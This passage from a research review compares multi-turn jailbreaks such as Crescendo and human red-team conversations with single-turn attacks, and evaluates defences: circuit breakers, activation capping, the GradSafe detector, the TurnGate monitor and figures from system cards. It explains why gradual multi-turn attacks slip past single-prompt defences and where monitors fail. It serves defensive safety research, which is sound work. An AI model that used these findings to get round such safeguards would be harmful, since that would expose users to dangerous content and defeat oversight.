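The two models start out identical, so the penalty starts at 1. Training pushes it towards 0, which turns the model's activations on harmful text away from the direction that used to produce such text. A second penalty keeps its activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. If the defended model begins a harmful answer, the answer should become incoherent. When researchers directly asked a defended version of Llama 3 8B for one kind of harmful article, it wrote a few broken phrases and then repeated one fragment many times.

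Zou's group found that circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of single-turn attacks not used in training to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an automated version of Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended Llama model. They planned 20 runs for each of ten harmful requests. In each run, the attacker had up to ten turns and could withdraw and replace up to ten messages.

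These two rates come from studies with different requests and attack budgets, and the difference in budget could matter a lot. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 3.8% chance of success per message gives a 54% chance over 20 messages, almost exactly the Crescendo result. The match is a coincidence, since Crescendo's opening messages aren't attempts to get the harmful content and some single-turn attacks also try many prompts. But repeated attempts alone could produce a gap this large, so the difference between 3.8% and 54.2% doesn't by itself show that Crescendo is a different kind of attack.

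The undefended model is a fairer comparison because it faced the same attack with the same requests and budget. Crescendo succeeded against it 64.2% of the time, so circuit breakers lowered the success rate by only ten percentage points, to 54.2%. If each attack made 20 attempts with equal chances of success, those rates correspond to a 5.0% chance per attempt without the defence and 3.8% with it, a cut of about a quarter. The cut is even smaller if we assume fewer attempts. A defence that cut the chance per attempt by nine-tenths would have lowered Crescendo's success rate to about 10%, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain why circuit breakers did so little.

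The size of the effect is uncertain, though. On some requests, the undefended model complied on nearly every run, so even a large cut in the chance of success per attempt might not show up in the results. The success rate on one request fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on another it rose by about ten percentage points. With 20 completed runs, every rate would be a multiple of 5%, but most of the published rates aren't, so some runs evidently weren't counted. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their judge models' verdicts sometimes didn't match their own definition of success.

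They suggest that circuit breakers fail here because they were trained on single-turn examples, whereas the model internally represents a Crescendo reply as mostly harmless. However, Crescendo generally still worked when they put the whole history into one message, so the defence failed because of the gradual build-up of content rather than the division into turns. A persona jailbreak often introduces the character in the first message, so a defence trained on single prompts may have a better chance of catching it.

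### Human testers and later defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, studied defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. Human testers who attacked the same defences over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models trained to forget it.

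This comparison changed both the attacker, from programs to people, and the format, from single prompts to conversations. The group released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. When Ha's group later merged such conversations into single prompts, the attacks usually still worked on models without these added defences. Much of the testers' advantage may therefore have come from what they wrote rather than from spreading it over several turns.

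Multi-turn attacks continued to outperform single-turn ones after 2024. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models for Cisco. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. Repeated attempts alone could produce a difference that large.

By fixing a few specific weaknesses, a developer could also sharply cut the success rate of single-turn attacks while leaving the model's handling of long conversations almost unchanged. In Cisco's later tests of closed models, Conley and Chang found that single-turn failures were concentrated in a few attack techniques and subjects, such as hate speech and specialised advice. They recommend fixing those first.

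Researchers have since begun to train defences on whole conversations. As He and colleagues describe, some fine-tune models on safe replies to multi-turn attacks, and others train models to prefer the safer of two replies at risky points in a dialogue. More recent methods account for how a reply affects later turns, or train an attacker and a defender against each other. In the view of He and colleagues, these defences make models more robust overall but don't identify which turn created the danger. A defence may miss risk that builds up early, or respond so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

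### Keeping a model near the Assistant

Activation capping works on the model's character instead of on harmful content. Lu and colleagues designed it to stop a model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At each token, it calculates the model's position on the Assistant Axis and compares it with a set limit, τ:

new h = h − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Despite its name, the cap acts as a floor, because higher positions are closer to the Assistant. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

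This example uses two activations, though a real model has thousands per layer. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5. Activations of (5, 5) have a position of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is above τ, so they stay the same. Activations of (1, 3) have a position of 3, which is 2 below τ. Adding 2 × v changes them to (2.2, 4.6), which has a position of exactly 5. The formula moves activations only along the axis, so the other information in them, such as the topic, stays the same.

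Lu and colleagues set the floor near the Assistant's typical position. Capping worked best when applied to several neighbouring layers at once (8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on their 1,100 persona-question pairs. The models did no worse overall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

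The researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best one using these same tests, so the method might do slightly worse on new prompts. Even with a 60% reduction, a persona prompt that worked 65% of the time before would still work 26% of the time on a single attempt.

The main test was single-turn. For longer conversations, the evidence comes from case studies in which the researchers replayed a user's messages with capping on. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused, and its position no longer dropped at the start. In two other conversations, a distressed user became increasingly attached to the model and withdrew from other people. Qwen and Llama encouraged this withdrawal when uncapped. With capping, they remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama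 recognised signs of serious distress that it had missed without capping.

These replays are encouraging because the cap applies separately to each token, so it shouldn't weaken as a conversation grows. But the users' messages were fixed, and a real attacker would respond to the model's new answers. A normal position also doesn't guarantee a refusal, as Qwen's mixed answers to the fake passport request showed. Lu and colleagues didn't test the method on the largest commercial models or on models trained to reason before answering, and they describe its use in real products as an open problem.

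### Finding the attack in the conversation

Other defences try to detect attacks without changing the model. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) tested GradSafe, an existing detector developed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's message with a short compliant opening to a reply and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights to make that opening more likely. Harmful messages tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of weights. The closer a new message's gradient is to the direction typical of harmful messages, the higher its score.

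The detector scored groups of one to seven consecutive user messages, and the highest score in each conversation was used. It also scored all the user messages together. It didn't read the model's replies, because it is meant to stop an attack before the model answers.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The test used the 537 attacks from the 2024 human testers, 149 successful automated Crescendo attacks and 2,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of real chats:

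| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector found human attacks fairly well, and it did best when it read one message at a time. Sheta and Masoudi think that adding harmless messages dilutes the signal from the harmful ones. Many of the human attacks seem to contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself, which fits the view that extra turns mainly provide more attempts. Crescendo messages, however, looked no more harmful than ordinary ones when scored singly, and less harmful when scored in groups. So the term "multi-turn attack" covers at least two kinds of attack. A single-prompt detector can partly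 catch the first kind message by message, but the harmful purpose of the second is hard to see in any one message.

The Qwen result limits what we can conclude about detection in general. The detector barely worked on Qwen, even on human attacks, and reading all the messages together was slightly better than reading them one by one. The WildChat sample also included some real jailbreak attempts, which counted as ordinary conversations and probably lowered the detector's measured performance. The researchers kept them because a real service would receive them too.

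False alarms are a bigger practical problem. In an easier test, where the ordinary conversations were short, model-written chats about subjects like cooking and travel, three-message groups gave an AUC of 0.98. But the threshold that worked best on those chats wrongly flagged 91% of the WildChat conversations. With a threshold suited to real chats, the best version still flagged a tenth of ordinary conversations and caught only about half of the human attacks.

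Taking the highest score in a conversation also makes false alarms more likely as the conversation gets longer, just as a judge's mistakes add up over many turns. A detector that works well on single prompts could become unusable in long chats even if attacks didn't change. Sheta and Masoudi recommend adjusting the threshold for conversation length.

### Training a monitor on short rewards

A monitor can instead read the whole dialogue and decide at each turn whether to let it continue. Wei and colleagues studied TurnGate, a monitor built on a small language model, to see whether the short effective horizon of many attacks had a counterpart in defence. TurnGate receives a reward for each decision during training. Its original training method judges the decision at turn i by adding up all the rewards from that turn to the last turn, T:

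training signal at turn i = r(i) + r(i + 1) + … + r(T)

In a five-turn conversation, the first decision therefore depends on five rewards and the last on only one. The researchers trained versions that counted fewer later rewards, down to one that used only r(i), the reward for the current turn.

The versions with the shortest and full reward windows performed almost equally well when each used its own best threshold for blocking. Their combined scores for sparing harmless conversations and stopping harmful ones were 0.661 and 0.664, and their AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were 0.810 and 0.809. Longer windows generally seemed better at the original shared threshold of 0.5, mostly because the versions produced scores on different scales. On a separate set of conversations, the best threshold was 0.34 for the shortest window and 0.46 for the full one, so 0.5 was especially unsuitable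 for the shortest.

One likely reason is that the reward for a single turn already indicates whether blocking was right at that turn, so later rewards add little. But every version read the whole dialogue up to each turn, so finding out how much history a monitor needs would take an experiment that shortens the dialogue.

The monitor's errors also show how hard the task is. At its best threshold, the version with full rewards blocked 22% of harmless conversations. Among harmful conversations, it blocked 40% at the turn where they first became dangerous and 38% before that turn, and missed the danger in the remaining 22%. Blocking early prevents harm, but it also stops users who haven't yet received or asked for anything clearly dangerous. This trade-off arises whenever an attack begins with harmless questions.

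### One instruction or repeated grounding

If a model drifts or loses an assigned role over time, a safety instruction given at the start might lose its effect too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, using 12-turn conversations built around nine synthetic personas. Each persona appeared in three conversations. The model received regular grounding in one, a safety-minded persona once in another, and no intervention in the third. Judge models then scored how far the model had endorsed unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4.

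Regular grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Compared with the one-time persona, it lowered the score by only 0.03 points, and the interval ran from a 0.20-point advantage for grounding to a 0.18-point advantage for the persona. If the safety persona had faded badly within 12 turns, repeated grounding should have done clearly better. The role of the student with ADHD, by contrast, faded sharply in conversations of similar length. The safety persona may have held up better because it is close to the model's default character, so the model is less likely to drift away from it.

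This is weak evidence because it comes from only 27 conversations. The researchers removed the interventions from the transcripts before scoring, but a program could still identify the condition from the model's replies 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The judges may therefore have picked up on differences in style. The study also measured agreement with unsupported beliefs, which is closer to the delusion case from Lu's group than to a jailbreak. A user attempting a jailbreak would actively work against the safety instruction, and might weaken it within 12 turns.

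### What developers report about new models

AI companies publish reports called system cards on the safety and abilities of new models, and some of them now include separate results for single-turn and multi-turn tests. If both kinds of test measured the same weakness, we would expect their results to rise and fall together across models.

In several recent cases, single-prompt defences didn't hold over a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower rate of harmless single-turn replies than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about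 illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

The subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length. A model can become safer in long conversations about one danger and less safe in equally long ones about another, so a single multi-turn score can hide changes in both directions. The comparisons are also between models, so they don't show whether any one model becomes easier to jailbreak as a conversation goes on.

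Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in single-turn and multi-turn tests. So text at the start of a conversation does seem to help even after several turns, as in the 27-conversation pilot. The tests don't rule out fading, because an instruction could lose half its effect by the tenth turn and still improve the average result.

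OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human testers trying to break the model. The improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. Those cases could include Crescendo attacks, but they could also include single messages with a long document attached. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be better at reading context in general rather than more resistant to attacks over a long conversation.
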